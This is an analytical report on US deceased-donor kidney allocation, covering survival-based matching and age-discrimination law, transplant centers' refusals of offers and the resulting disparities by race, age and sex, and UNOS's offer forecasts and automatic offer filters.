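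The remaining proposal was a compromise in which the 20% of adults with the longest expected survival would get priority for the best 20% of kidneys, and expected survival would not affect who got the other 80%. The committee replaced LYFT with the four-factor EPTS, which estimates survival after a transplant but does not subtract survival without one. The committee did not rule out extending the match to more kidneys later.

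The OPTN projected that the whole package would add 8,380 years of life annually. It calculated this by multiplying the number of transplants in the simulation by the median lifespan after transplant, which rose from 11.82 years to 12.73. Nearly all of the rise appeared once the simulation included survival matching, the new antibody points and wider sharing.

But a lifespan after transplant includes years the patient would have lived anyway. The simulation's estimate of the median years gained over staying on the waiting list rose only from 5.01 to 5.27. Applying the OPTN's method to those figures gives a gain of about 2,100 years annually, a quarter of the published total. Much of the projected improvement came from choosing recipients who would have lived longer even without a transplant.

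### Whether predicting from age is discrimination

The Age Discrimination Act of 1975 bars programs that receive federal financial assistance from excluding people because of age. It has a wide exception for programs that use age as "a factor necessary to the normal operation" of the program or to an objective set by statute. Under the regulations, a program may use age as a proxy for a characteristic that it needs to know but that is impractical to measure directly.

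Federal health officials applied this test to both plans. They told the OPTN that the 15-year limit looked arbitrary, because a candidate whose age differs from the donor's by 16 years is not clinically very different from one whose age differs by 14. They did not object to using age in EPTS, because it was a suitable proxy for conditions such as heart disease that the OPTN's data did not cover.

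Eidelson (2013), in *Kidney Allocation and the Limits of the Age Discrimination Act*, found this distinction hard to defend. EPTS also has a sharp cutoff, and patients just above it are clinically no different from those just below. The combined score is more accurate than age alone, but that improvement comes from the other three factors, so it doesn't justify including age. Both plans use age to predict how long the patient will live, and he suggested that officials may have accepted the second because it looked more medical.

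He thought the rule could still survive a legal challenge, though he called his conclusions tentative because courts had rarely interpreted the exception. The main obstacle is an example in the government's commentary on its rules, in which a medical school may not reject applicants over 35 on the ground that younger graduates will practice longer. The exception does not cover such "broad notions of efficiency." The OPTN has a better case than the school because federal regulations expressly require it to seek the best use of organs and avoid wasting them.

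Older patients might also struggle to find someone to sue under the age law. Eidelson assumed that it covers transplant hospitals. But in *Welch*, Judge Crenshaw held in 2025 that UNOS receives no "federal financial assistance" under a civil rights law, and the age law uses the same phrase.

Eidelson's deeper objection is that a public rule that puts older people in a lower class for a lifesaving treatment may convey that they matter less, even if the rule is accurate and its designers meant only that older people have fewer years left to save. He compared it with the Environmental Protection Agency's decision in 2002 to value the lives of people over 70 at about two-fifths less than others in two analyses. Protesters wore price tags to an agency meeting. The age law doesn't address this objection, because its test is only whether age is a good enough means to the program's ends.

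The objection has some force against EPTS, but less than against the 15-year plan. Under EPTS, a healthy 54-year-old gets priority over a 30-year-old who has diabetes and has been on dialysis for five years, so the rule's public meaning is at least not simply that the young come first.

### The arguments for and against favoring long survival

The argument for the rule is that it reduces waste. A kidney that could last 20 years does less good in someone who will die after five, and a young recipient who outlives a poor kidney returns to the list for another. Giorgakis and colleagues report that half of kidneys with a KDPI of 0–20 last at least 11.4 years, compared with 5.6 years for those above 85. They also cite Wolfe and colleagues' estimates of how long patients who joined the list between 1991 and 1997 would live.

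| Age | Years of life without a transplant | Years of life with one | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 26 | 39 | 13 |
| 20–39 | 14 | 31 | 17 |
| 40–59 | 11 | 22 | 11 |
| 60–74 | 6 | 10 | 4 |

These figures are old, but they support giving young adults some priority if the aim is to maximize the years gained. Over a shorter period, older patients can gain more. *Predicting 5-year survival after kidney transplantation in Colombia* used an estimator based on KDPI and EPTS to predict how much a transplant would raise five-year survival. The predicted gain was 24 percentage points for patients over 65 and 18.4 for younger adults. Older patients are much more likely to die soon without a kidney, so they have more to gain in the first few years and less afterwards. EPTS doesn't measure either gain because it doesn't account for survival on dialysis.

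Persad (2019), a law professor at the University of Denver, instead defends age criteria by appealing to fairness over a whole life. He argues that they can be fair because they consider both the years a patient stands to gain and the years already lived. A 25-year-old who dies misses far more of life than a 70-year-old who dies. This is a stronger reason for considering age than efficiency is, and it answers part of Eidelson's worry, because everyone who reaches old age was once young.

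The idea that everyone should get a fair share of life fits EPTS badly, though. In the OPTN's worked examples, a 52-year-old not yet on dialysis scores 18%, while a 22-year-old with type 1 diabetes, two earlier transplants and almost seven years of dialysis scores 32%. Only the older candidate gets priority, unless the younger one joined the list before turning 18. Fair shares of life would require the reverse. Giorgakis and colleagues make a similar complaint about a 27-year-old with diabetes and two failed transplants, who scores about the same as a healthy 64-year-old.

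Opponents argue from need. Ross and Thistlethwaite (2012), in *Age Should Not Be Considered in the Allocation of Deceased Donor Kidneys*, reject the use of age among adults. According to Eidelson, they also hold that candidates are entitled to an equal chance of a kidney, but not to one that will last equally long. On that view, giving older patients shorter-lived kidneys is acceptable as long as they are as likely as anyone else to get a kidney.

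In its 2012 proposal, the OPTN criticized ranking by waiting time because candidates are not equally able to survive the wait. That criticism also supports the case for older patients, perhaps unintentionally, because EPTS gives priority to the candidates best able to survive the wait. *Survival of ESRD Patients with an EPTS > 90%* (2020) notes that deaths on the list are especially common among candidates with high scores. Liver allocation gives priority to the patients most likely to die, but kidney allocation has no equivalent, perhaps because dialysis keeps most patients alive for years.

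The life-years argument is the strongest of these arguments for the rule, but only for an age difference as large as that between a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old. It supports the cutoff at 54 much less.

### Transplants by age after 2014

The share of kidneys going to older adults fell when the new system began. *Burden of excess mortality after implementation of the new kidney allocation system* compared 20,345 recipients from before the change with 4,605 from after it.

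| Age of recipient | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| 18–45 | 24.7% | 32.1% |
| 46–55 | 24.1% | 23.1% |
| 56–65 | 31.3% | 28.3% |
| 66 and over | 19.8% | 16.5% |

Survival matching was only one cause. After the change, recipients had spent longer on dialysis, and more of them, especially young ones, had antibodies against almost every donor. The new waiting-time and antibody rules moved these candidates up. Early results also tend to exaggerate a reform's effect, because the people whom the old rules had held back all move up at once.

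The fall did not last. Booker and Lentine and colleagues found that people aged 65 or over now receive about 30% of deceased donors' kidneys and have the highest transplant rate of any adult age group. They made up about 21% of the waiting list in 2021. Since 2014, older candidates as a group have therefore not lost their chance of getting a kidney of some kind, though the rates exclude patients whom centers never listed.

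*Deceased Donor Renal Allograft Utility in Adult Single and Multi-organ Transplantation* found that recipients over 65 who needed only a kidney received one with a KDPI below 35 much less often than recipients of the same age who also received another organ. Patients who need two organs are outside the ordinary ranking, so this difference suggests that the ranking, and not only medical caution about age, keeps the best kidneys from older people.

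The same study found that kidney-only recipients in the top 20% had waited nearly 400 days less than the rest. Priority must explain some of this gap, but the two groups would differ even if the rule had no effect, because time on dialysis worsens EPTS and people who have waited a long time tend to drop out of the top group before their transplant.

### Whether older patients gain from high-KDPI kidneys

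Older patients can often get a transplant sooner by accepting a kidney with a KDPI above 85. However, the ranking does not match these kidneys to older patients in the way that it matches the best kidneys to people with low EPTS scores.

In one comparison of transplant recipients aged 65 or over, those with high-KDPI kidneys had waited a median of 2.7 years, and those with low-KDPI kidneys 3.5 years. After a median of almost five years, 86.2% of the high-KDPI kidneys and 85.1% of the low-KDPI kidneys were still working, and neither kidney nor patient survival differed significantly. The comparison included only people who got a transplant, so it left out those who died or became too ill while waiting for a better kidney, and may understate the benefit of accepting sooner. But surgeons choose which high-KDPI kidneys to use, so the result applies to the better ones and doesn't prove that the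 rest would do as well.

The projections from the 1990s support the same conclusion. A patient aged 60 to 74 could expect six more years without a transplant, so an extra ten months of waiting would use up about a seventh of that time. With a transplant, the patient could expect ten years, and a kidney with a median life of 5.6 years would cover more than half of them. Waiting may still be reasonable for a healthy 65-year-old who is not yet on dialysis, but the case for accepting is much clearer for someone like the 68-year-old described by Giorgakis and colleagues, who has diabetes, has been on dialysis for four years and has an EPTS of 94%.

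Giorgakis and colleagues, surgeons at the University of North Carolina, want the OPTN to return to age matching. They describe older patients who turn down a kidney from a donor of their own age and keep competing for younger ones, while the refused kidney goes unused or to someone younger. Their proposal would face the same legal objection as the 2011 plan. Strict matching would also give each young adult nearly four times as many donors as each older patient, even before subtracting the older kidneys that centers refuse. By their figures, people aged 65 or over were 21.1% of the waiting list in 2021 but about 11% of donors, while those aged 18 to 34 were 11.4% of the list and about 23% of donors.

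They also propose a cap on the waiting time that candidates can earn before dialysis. At present, a 68-year-old who has never had dialysis can outrank a 40-year-old who has spent five years on it. A cap would help many Black and Hispanic candidates, who join the list before dialysis much less often than White candidates. But the waiting time that the OPTN restored to Black candidates in 2023 also dates from before dialysis, and a cap would take some of it away unless that time were exempt.

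## Which patients are offered kidneys and whose offers are refused

The candidate ranked first on a match run gets the first chance at a kidney, but the candidate's transplant center decides whether to accept it. Mohan, Yu and colleagues report in *Outcomes for Patients With a Deceased Donor Kidney Offer* that 16% of the kidneys transplanted in 2022 went to the candidate ranked first. Centers had refused the other 84% for at least one higher-ranked candidate. The ranking formula doesn't govern these refusals, so two candidates with equal points can have very different chances of a transplant if one's center is more cautious, or if a center accepts offers more readily for some of its patients than for others.

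### How a center answers an offer

When an offer arrives, a surgeon or kidney specialist on call weighs the donor's age, history and test results against the needs of the candidate. The center can accept, refuse, or accept provisionally in case the centers of higher-ranked candidates refuse. National records store each answer as a letter: Y for an acceptance, N for a refusal, Z for a provisional acceptance and B for a bypassed candidate, according to *Quantifying Center-level Aggressiveness in Transplanting Suboptimal, Deceased Donor Kidneys*. A center that refuses also enters a code for its reason, such as the donor's age, the candidate's health, antibodies or a logistical problem. The OPTN introduced more detailed codes in December 2021, but they still record only the center's own account of why it refused.

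In the earlier match run, Paul ranked first for a kidney with a KDPI of 50. If his center refuses it, the offer moves to Grace's center. Paul keeps his points and will probably rank high for the next suitable kidney, which gives his surgeon some reason to hold out for a better one. Mohan and colleagues write that centers decline most offers without involving the patient, who often does not know that the offer existed, so Paul may never hear about this one.

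The National Kidney Foundation's *Giving People on the Kidney Transplant Waitlist a Voice in Organ Offers* argues that patients who learn why a center turned down a kidney can have a say in later decisions. Calling patients about every refusal would be impractical when they get dozens of offers a year. A regular summary would be much easier and would show patients whether the center was waiting for the kind of kidney they wanted.

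### The rise in refusals

| | 2015 | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers generated by match runs | 7.9 million | 13.7 million | 29.3 million |
| Transplanted kidneys accepted for the first-ranked candidate | 21% | 24% | 16% |
| Median days from becoming active to first offer | 20 | 13 | 5 |

These figures from Mohan and colleagues overstate how many decisions doctors make. About nine in ten offers in 2022 were for kidneys that were never transplanted, and such a kidney can be offered to thousands of candidates before the OPO stops trying to place it. The kidneys that were transplanted took 2.78 million offers to place, or 43 for each candidate who received at least one. Centers can also set filters that decline certain kidneys automatically, and these accounted for 29% of that year's refusals of kidneys that were eventually transplanted. Another 14% of those refusals were for logistical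 reasons.

In the same study, the median center's yearly offers rose from 296 to 6,050, mostly because the study followed only people who joined the list from 2015 onwards. Its first year covers only that year's new arrivals, while its last covers eight years of them. *Increased volume of organ offers* (Cron, 2023) gives a better measure because it counts each donor only once per center. When the 250-mile circle began in March 2021, the 185 centers in that study each received about 32 more offers a month than the earlier trend predicted, and the monthly number then grew faster than before.

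The circle probably contributed to the fall in first-choice acceptance from 24% to 16%, because it put candidates from many more centers near the top of each match run. But new performance measures for OPOs arrived around the same time, and Mohan and colleagues cannot separate the two effects.

### Deaths and removals after refused offers

Mohan and colleagues followed 180,039 adults who joined the waiting list between 2015 and 2022 and received at least one offer of a kidney that a center later transplanted. By the end of 2022, 37.7% had received a kidney from a deceased donor and 14.7% from a living donor. Another 7.4% had died on the list, 12.7% had left it without a transplant, and 27.5% were still waiting. About half of those who left had become too ill for a transplant, so nearly 25,000 people died or became too ill after at least one such offer.

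The candidates who died had received a median of 25 offers, compared with 14 for those who got a deceased donor's kidney. But they had spent about three times as long on the list since their first offer, so the higher number does not mean that centers were quicker to refuse kidneys for them. They were also sicker (67% had diabetes, compared with 39% of deceased-donor recipients), and some might not have survived surgery. Still, half of those who died received their first offer within 16 days of becoming active, so a shortage of kidneys cannot fully explain their deaths.

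The problem is older than the present system. *Risk Aversion, Organ Utilization and Changing Behavior*, a review, describes a study by Husain and colleagues that covered 280,041 kidney candidates between 2008 and 2015. About 30% of them died or left the list after a center had declined at least one offer for them. The newer study's figure of 20% is weak evidence of improvement because that study followed only new candidates, many of them for a short time, while Husain's included people who had already been waiting when it began.

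Lentine and colleagues report that 3,743 candidates came off the list in 2024 because they had died and 4,901 because they were too sick for a transplant. Those totals include people who never received an offer.

### When a center passes over its own top candidate

A center often refuses a kidney for one patient and accepts it for another of its own patients. King, Husain and colleagues measured this in *Characterization of Transplant Center Decisions to Allocate Kidneys to Candidates* (2023), at 11 centers that had no local competitors between 2015 and 2019. Since every candidate at the top of a local match run belonged to the same center, that center could choose freely among them.

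The 11 centers gave 68% of 4,668 locally donated kidneys to someone other than their highest-ranked candidate. These kidneys typically went to the fourth-ranked candidate. Across all 231 centers that transplanted kidneys from local match runs in 2019, 76% of those kidneys went to a lower-ranked candidate at the same center. After the 250-mile circle introduced competition, the share at the original 11 centers was 61%.

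Donor age or kidney quality was the stated reason for 65% of the refusals. The same center then used the kidney for another patient, so it must have thought the kidney wrong for the first patient rather than unusable. When centers gave quality as the reason, the patient they passed over usually had a longer expected survival than the recipient, by a median of 10 EPTS points. That fits a policy of saving longer-lasting kidneys for patients likely to live longer, as the national rules do only for the best 20% of kidneys. Such a policy fits less well with how centers handled kidneys with a KDPI of 20 or less. Only 44% of these kidneys went to the center's top candidate, and centers still cited donor age or quality for 40% of the refusals.

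Many of these patients received a somewhat better kidney by waiting. Among people who both joined the list and received a transplant during the study, those whom the center had passed over had a median KDPI of 59 for the first kidney they were offered and 47 for the one they received. But their median wait from listing to transplant was 10.4 months, compared with 3.7 months for the others. The best kidney offered to them had a median KDPI of 28, so their centers had also refused better kidneys than the ones they received.

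The table shows the share of recipients whom their center had passed over at least once, calculated from the study's counts.

| Recipients | Passed over at least once |
|---|---|
| White | 45% |
| Black | 51% |
| Asian | 53% |
| Hispanic, of any race | 43% |
| Women | 45% |
| Men | 50% |
| Blood type B | 33% |
| Blood type O | 51% |
| Body mass index of 30 or more | 51% |
| Body mass index below 30 | 45% |

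King and colleagues did not adjust these comparisons for health, size or blood type. The comparisons also leave out everyone who never received a transplant, including any who died after their center passed them over.

### Race and ethnicity

After a first offer, patients' outcomes differ by race mainly in the kind of donor whose kidney they receive. The percentages below are unadjusted and come from the counts in Mohan and colleagues.

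| By the end of 2022 | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceased donor's kidney | 34.2% | 43.2% | 37.0% | 35.5% |
| Living donor's kidney | 23.3% | 6.3% | 11.9% | 11.2% |
| Either | 57.5% | 49.5% | 48.9% | 46.7% |
| Died waiting | 7.4% | 7.5% | 7.4% | 7.5% |
| Left the list | 12.6% | 13.8% | 11.7% | 10.6% |
| Still waiting | 22.5% | 29.2% | 32.0% | 35.2% |

White candidates have the lowest share of deceased donors' kidneys partly because nearly a quarter of them found a living donor, often within months. Figures that combine living-donor and deceased-donor transplants are therefore a poor guide to the national system. *Identifying when racial and ethnic disparities arise along the continuum* found that 75.9% of White candidates received a kidney from either type of donor within five years, compared with 58.1% of Black and Hispanic candidates. *Sociodemographic Disparities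 in Adults with Kidney Failure* separated the two types and found that Black patients had 60% lower odds of receiving a living donor's kidney. Their odds of receiving a deceased donor's kidney were 23% lower, but the margin of error ran from 49% lower to 16% higher, so the gap could be large or absent.

In the most recent data, from 2024, Black adults had the highest transplant rate, and the gap is wider among children. Lentine and colleagues report 51.4 deceased-donor transplants per 100 years of waiting for Black children, 34.6 for Hispanic children and 30.0 for White children. White adults made up 35.1% of the list and received 33.5% of deceased donors' kidneys.

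These rates are compatible with the 22% disadvantage that McKinney and colleagues found for Black adults, because they compared candidates with the same dialysis time at listing and most of their data predate the restored waiting time. The gap was wider after the first year on the list. It remained when the researchers accounted for differences between centers, although they did not publish that result.

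Mohan and colleagues do not break down the number of offers by race, and the national evidence on refusals is old. Medical Xpress' *US transplant centers frequently refuse deceased donor kidneys* (2017) describes a study in which Anne Huml and colleagues examined 7 million offers made between 2007 and 2012, all for kidneys that centers eventually transplanted. After adjustment for patient, donor and center, Hispanic candidates were 4% less likely than White candidates to have an offer accepted. The American Society of Nephrology (2017) said such refusals "may contribute to racial and ethnic disparities in access to transplantation."

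The 11 centers in King's study passed over Black and Asian recipients more often than White recipients, and Hispanic recipients slightly less often than others. The Black–White gap would probably be wider among recipients with the same blood type, because the centers passed over type B recipients least often, and Black candidates are about twice as likely as White candidates to have type B.

### Age

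The youngest and oldest adults now receive deceased donors' kidneys at the highest rates. In 2024, candidates aged 18 to 34 received 24.1 transplants per 100 years of waiting, compared with 22.0 for those aged 35 to 49, according to Lentine and colleagues. The rate for those aged 65 or over was slightly higher than 24.1, and was the highest of any age group for the first time since 2014. Kidneys with high KDPI scores made up 9.5% of deceased-donor transplants that year, up from 6.8% in 2023. Older patients are the most likely to accept such kidneys, so the two changes are probably connected.

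Candidates must agree to consider kidneys scoring above 85 before they can be offered one. Only 63.7% of those aged 65 or over, and 47.8% of those aged 50 to 64, had agreed. The rest therefore do not appear in the refusal statistics for these kidneys. Some will have made an informed choice to wait, and others may have followed the advice of a center that seldom uses such kidneys.

Centers show little sign of discriminating by age among their own patients when they respond to offers. At the 11 centers King studied, the median age was 53 both for recipients who had been passed over and for those who had not. However, an older patient has less time to get another offer after a refusal. In the study by Mohan and colleagues, candidates who died or left the list had joined it at an average age of 57, compared with 52 for those who received a deceased donor's kidney. The study also found that adults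 aged 18 to 40 were considerably more likely than older ones to get a transplant after their first offer, but that result includes living donors' kidneys, which go more often to younger patients.

### Sex

Women do somewhat better than men once they are on the list and receiving offers. By the end of 2022, 40.4% of the women in Mohan's study had received a deceased donor's kidney, compared with 36.0% of the men, and 6.5% of the women and 8.0% of the men had died waiting. Almost equal shares of women and men had received a living donor's kidney. Lentine and colleagues report that women have had a slightly higher deceased-donor transplant rate every year since 2016.

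Centers also seem to refuse fewer kidneys for women. Huml and colleagues found that men were 7% less likely than women to have an offer accepted, after the same adjustments for patient, donor and center. In King's study, centers also passed over men more often.

Antibodies could explain part of this. Women more often have a high cPRA, and a surgeon who expects a long wait for the next compatible kidney has good reason to accept the current offer. Body size could also matter, since a small donor's kidney may be enough for a small woman but not for a large man. Women whom no center has listed receive no offers, so neither factor helps them.

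### Evidence from hearts, livers and lungs

The most detailed study of race and refusals, *Lost in Transplantation* (Adam, Bermea and colleagues, 2025), covers hearts, livers and lungs rather than kidneys. It analyzed offers to more than 160,000 candidates between 2010 and 2020. It compared offers within the same center and year, adjusting for the donor's condition, the candidate's priority score and health, how well their sizes matched, and average income in the candidate's zip code. It counted only refusals that centers attributed to the donor's age, quality or size, because tissue types vary with race and the records do not show them for candidates who never received a transplant.

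Centers had 20% lower odds of accepting a lung for a Black candidate than for a similar White candidate, and 7% lower odds of accepting a liver, but showed no such gap for hearts. The liver gap was 17% before the researchers adjusted for candidates' health in detail, which suggests that the liver priority score misses conditions that are more common in Black patients and make surgeons hesitate. Candidates whose center declined an organ died sooner than similar candidates who received one.

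Hammaad Adam told MIT (2025) that clinical conditions the study did not control for might be more common in Black patients, so the results do not show that the doctors were biased. But patients who rank first and then have fewer offers accepted are at a disadvantage, whatever the reason.

A different study of hearts shows why adjusting for center matters. Black patients were less likely than White patients to have their first heart offer accepted, but the difference was no longer evident after the researchers accounted for variation between centers, according to ReachMD. The disadvantage in that study came mostly from where Black patients were listed, so the remedy would be to change the most cautious centers rather than to look for unequal treatment within each one.

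The size of these gaps cannot be applied to kidneys, because the gaps vary too much between organs and dialysis lets a kidney patient survive a refusal that might kill someone waiting for a liver. Kidney ranking also depends mainly on waiting time and uses no severity score that could measure a patient's illness inaccurately in the same way. The study does suggest that a gap can arise after patients are ranked, even within a single center, and that researchers should test for this in kidney offers made since 2021.

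Adam and colleagues also found that centers had about 10% to 13% higher odds of accepting an organ when the donor and candidate were of the same race. A preference like this would hurt Black kidney candidates, because only 14% of deceased kidney donors in 2024 were Black, less than half the Black share of the waiting list. It would have little medical justification. *Deceased Donor Characteristics and Kidney Transplant Outcomes* cites British data in which matching by ethnicity did not help patients survive longer, and American data in which Black recipients did better with Black donors' kidneys only if the donor's heart had stopped before donation. About half of Black donors' transplanted kidneys go to Black recipients, but tissue matching and living near the donor could explain this without any preference by surgeons.

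### Why centers refuse

Many offers are refused because the kidney is a poor medical match for the patient. A kidney expected to last six years may suit a 70-year-old but not a 30-year-old, and a kidney from a small donor may be inadequate for a large recipient. In King's study, 29% of the passed-over recipients with obesity had at least one offer refused because of the donor's size or weight, compared with 17% of those without obesity. Since Black candidates are more likely than White candidates to have severe obesity, size matching could account for some of the racial difference at those centers.

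Centers differ widely in how often they accept similar offers, and fit cannot explain the difference. In Huml's data, a center at the 75th percentile of willingness to accept was about 2.3 times as likely to take a kidney as one at the 25th percentile. Acceptance varies even more for hearts. *Risk Aversion, Organ Utilization and Changing Behavior* cites a study in which centers' acceptance rates for the first-ranked patient ranged from 12.3% to 61.5% after adjustment for donor, candidate and geography. Each 10% increase in a center's acceptance rate was associated with 27% lower mortality on its waiting list, and transplants at centers that accepted more did no worse over five years.

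In *Disparities in Acceptance of Deceased Donor Kidneys Between the United States and France* (2019), Olivier Aubert and colleagues found that American hospitals left 17.9% of recovered kidneys unused between 2004 and 2014, compared with 9.1% in France. The average donor of a transplanted kidney was about 51 in France and 37 in the United States, so kidney quality alone is unlikely to explain the higher American rate, which has since risen to 29.3%. The study's simulation suggested that American centers would have transplanted 62% of the kidneys they discarded if they had followed French practice. The real figure might have been lower, because the estimate assumes that centers could have found a suitable patient and an operating room in time.

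Accepting more lower-quality kidneys might also narrow the racial gap. Matthew Kaufmann, who helped model a 25% increase in transplant rates, told HCPLive (2026) that the health benefits would be greater for Black and Hispanic patients because they tend to wait longer. In the same model, using more lower-quality kidneys was cost-effective for people aged 65 or over.

The effect of a candidate's location is hard to separate from the effect of centers' caution in accepting kidneys. A 250-mile circle around Washington, D.C., contains about 60 million people, while one around Salt Lake City contains about 5 million, so candidates in the two places face very different competition. Mohan and colleagues argue that much of the remaining variation between places comes from centers' readiness to accept kidneys rather than from the supply. If so, adjusting for location removes part of the effect of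 refusals along with the effect of distance. This matters most for Latino candidates, whose disadvantage disappeared when McKinney and colleagues adjusted for donation service area.

Bias against individual patients remains possible, but it probably explains only a small part of the gap for Latino candidates. If two groups received offers equally often but centers were 4% less likely to accept each offer for one group, that group would receive transplants about 4% more slowly. Latino candidates received transplants 27% more slowly than similar White candidates over the whole of McKinney's study. The kidney evidence for Black candidates is too limited for the same calculation, because King's comparison is unadjusted and covers only 11 centers.

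## Forecasts, filters and ratings used when a kidney is offered

A surgeon who refuses a kidney in the hope that a better one will come in time usually does not know how likely that is. DonorNet, the UNOS software through which centers receive and answer offers, now shows an estimate of that likelihood. It also blocks the kinds of offers that a center has habitually refused. SRTR rates each center by comparing the number of offers it accepts with the number a statistical model predicts.

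Clinicians' unaided judgments are not very consistent. In July 2022, UNOS researchers sent simulated offers to 57 kidney surgeons and kidney specialists, ten a week for two weeks. Two offers in the second week repeated earlier ones with only the names changed. UNOS's *Three studies examine offer acceptance practices* reports that about 20% of participants changed their decision on each repeated offer, with no consistent shift towards accepting or declining.

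### The next-offer forecast

UNOS built the forecasting tool with Accenture Federal Services, a technology consultancy, after an OPTN committee recommended looking into the idea in 2019. The tool appeared in the mobile version of DonorNet on January 18, 2023 (UNOS, *Available now*, 2023), and in the desktop version on February 7, 2024 (UNOS, *Now available*, 2024). It covers only offers to adults.

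One of its two models estimates how long the candidate would wait for the next offer of a good kidney, which the surgeon can define as one with a KDPI below 50 or below 30. The estimate counts only time when the candidate is active on the list, up to the point when the candidate is first in line for such a kidney. The screen shows how long it would take for 50% and for 90% of similar patients to get that offer. UNOS lists the inputs as blood type, cPRA, time on dialysis, the candidate's place on the current match run, and geography.

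The other model estimates the risk that the candidate will die before that offer comes, using factors such as age, time on dialysis and diabetes. It also plots expected survival over three years without a transplant.

Paul and Grace, from the earlier match run, were both in line for a kidney with a KDPI of 50. Grace's antibodies rule out 92% of donors, while Paul has no antibodies that rule out donors. The waits below are invented, and both patients have the same 6% yearly risk of death so that only the wait differs.

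| Next offer with a KDPI below 50 | Paul | Grace |
|---|---|---|
| Half of similar patients get one within | 1 month | 10 months |
| Risk of dying in that time | 0.5% | 5% |
| Nine in ten get one within | 4 months | 30 months |
| Risk of dying in that time | 2% | 14% |

If the surgeon has doubts about the kidney, Paul loses very little by refusing it. If Grace refuses it, she has a one-in-ten chance of waiting more than two and a half years for another good offer, so the case for accepting is much stronger for her.

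However, the forecast estimates survival without a transplant but not with the kidney on offer, so the surgeon cannot compare the two from the forecast alone. The next offer may not lead to a transplant, because the center may refuse that one too.

Early versions of the models also made no adjustment for smaller hospitals and left out some sources of priority, such as having been a living donor, according to the developers in the Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's presentation *Transplant Decision Making Tools* (2023). UNOS revised the forecast in December 2023 to include each hospital's past rate of offers and to cover candidates with a cPRA above 98%. The revision lengthened the predicted wait for most offers, so the earlier forecasts were probably too optimistic, which would have made refusing a kidney look safer than it was.

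The inputs that UNOS has named do not include race or sex, but the forecasts will still differ between groups. Predicted waits should be longer for candidates with type B blood (more common among Black candidates) or many antibodies (more common among women). Predicted risks of death should be higher for older candidates and those with diabetes. If surgeons respond as UNOS intends, they will accept more kidneys for these patients, who would get transplants sooner but with lower-quality kidneys on average.

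Jacob Mansy, a physician assistant who screens offers at Scripps Green Hospital in California, says in UNOS's *Predicting the future to help patients today* that the tool helps with marginal kidneys, "especially for our older patients." Estimated waits in southern California are seven to ten years, depending on blood type.

### Tests on simulated and real offers

Before the launch, *An experiment on the impact of predictive analytics on kidney offers acceptance* (McCulloh, Stewart and colleagues, 2023) tested such forecasts on 53 transplant professionals. Each saw 16 simulated offers online, and the researchers varied which forecasts appeared with them. Participants agreed with each other more and felt more confident when they saw forecasts of the time to a better offer and of the patient's risk of death, and when the risk was described as a chance of dying instead of a chance of surviving.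 A graph of the patient's risk with and without the transplant sped up decisions but did not change them.

The developers also reported in a presentation that the forecasts helped people accept in hard cases and refuse in easy ones. But the published summary of the experiment reports no overall rise in acceptance, and people can agree and still be wrong if the whole group is too cautious. Only about half the participants were surgeons or kidney specialists, and most of the rest were coordinators or administrators. None of them were deciding for a real patient. Ian McCulloh, the lead author, was also chief data scientist at the company that helped build the tool.

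UNOS then tried the tool on real offers at 15 centers during 2022. It matched each center with one that did not have the tool, based on location, number of transplants and the racial diversity of their waiting lists. UNOS's *Predictive analytics* reports that the pilot centers' acceptance rate rose from 16.8% to 19.7% on offers viewed in the mobile app, and that a risk-adjusted comparison with the matched centers showed the tool was helping.

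This is better evidence than the experiment, but UNOS does not give the size of the adjusted effect, so the tool may account for much less than the full 2.9 percentage points. In its announcement of the national launch, written during the pilot, UNOS said the tool had caused no unintended effects on acceptance rates or response times, but did not mention a benefit. Neither account compares results by the patient's race, age or sex, although UNOS had used racial diversity to pair the centers.

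UNOS still lists the tool as available free to every adult kidney program. It gives no figures for how many programs use the tool or how often surgeons open it, so the size of any national effect is unknown.

### How past refusals become a filter

Centers have long been able to set simple limits, such as a maximum donor age, and the software skips their candidates when a kidney falls outside those limits. Yu, King and colleagues (2024) found in *Use of Offer Bypass Filters under the Circular Kidney Allocation System* that centers barely changed these settings after the 250-mile circle brought them more offers. The median center left 66 of 91 settings open in January 2021 and 68 in April 2022. The researchers suggest that centers may fear missing a good kidney or lack the time to review their settings.

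Since January 27, 2022, DonorNet has also had offer filters, which can combine several donor characteristics. A center can write its own filters or use ones that the software derives from the center's record. *Optimizing Usage of Offer Filters* (Hager and White, 2023) describes how the software derives them. The software takes the center's offers from the past year, keeps only those for kidneys that some center went on to transplant, and excludes offers made after another center had accepted the kidney. Among the remaining offers, it looks for combinations of donor characteristics that cover at least 20 donors from whom the center transplanted no kidneys.

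Suppose a center was offered kidneys last year from 24 donors who were over 60, had diabetes and died more than 250 nautical miles away. The center took none of the kidneys, and other centers transplanted all of them. The software can then propose a filter that blocks all such offers.

Twenty refusals in a row are weak evidence that a center has a settled policy. A center that would accept one such donor in 20 still has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of refusing 20 in a row. The software also searches many combinations of traits, which makes it more likely to find runs of refusals that are partly due to chance.

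At first, the filters were off unless a center turned them on, and 125 programs had done so by March 31, 2023. On November 14, 2024, the OPTN made the software's own filters the default for every program except those that treat only children. Its kidney committee had heard about the change that October (OPTN, 2024). The software generates new filters every six months, and centers can change or remove them. OPTN (2025) figures compare the six months before the change with the six months after, except for the program counts, which are from the start of the first period and the end of the second.

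| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Programs with active filters | 161 | 190 |
| Share of offers filtered out | 17.6% | 26.8% |
| Donors filtered out by the average program | 22.3% | 27.5% |
| Median time from first to last offer notice | 1.57 hours | 1.17 hours |

The 190 programs are roughly four-fifths of the national total. Many already had their own filters and switched the software's off again, so the default had less effect there than one might expect from the rule.

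Filters clearly reduce the number of offers that staff must answer. Toll, McGehee and colleagues report in *Kidney Programs Can Filter Off a Majority of Their Unwanted Organ Offers* that some centers in a 2020 pilot did more transplants despite receiving at least 75% fewer offers. The evidence that filters save kidneys is much weaker. After the voluntary launch, non-use rose from 24.7% to 26.8%, and the time from first offer to acceptance grew by 36 minutes. Other changes, including the growing number of donors, could have caused both increases. Since the filters became the default, offers have moved faster, but kidneys have spent about as long on ice as before.

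### Offers that nobody at the center sees

A 70-year-old may have agreed to consider kidneys with a KDPI above 85 but be listed at a center whose filter blocks such kidneys from far away. Even if the patient is first on the match run for one of them, the software moves on to another center's candidate without notifying the surgeon. In an ordinary refusal, a doctor at least has the chance to notice that the kidney suits the patient.

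The software derives its filters without using information about candidates. If a center refused a certain kind of kidney 20 times because the candidates at the top of those match runs were young, the resulting filter would also block that kind of kidney for the center's 70-year-old candidates.

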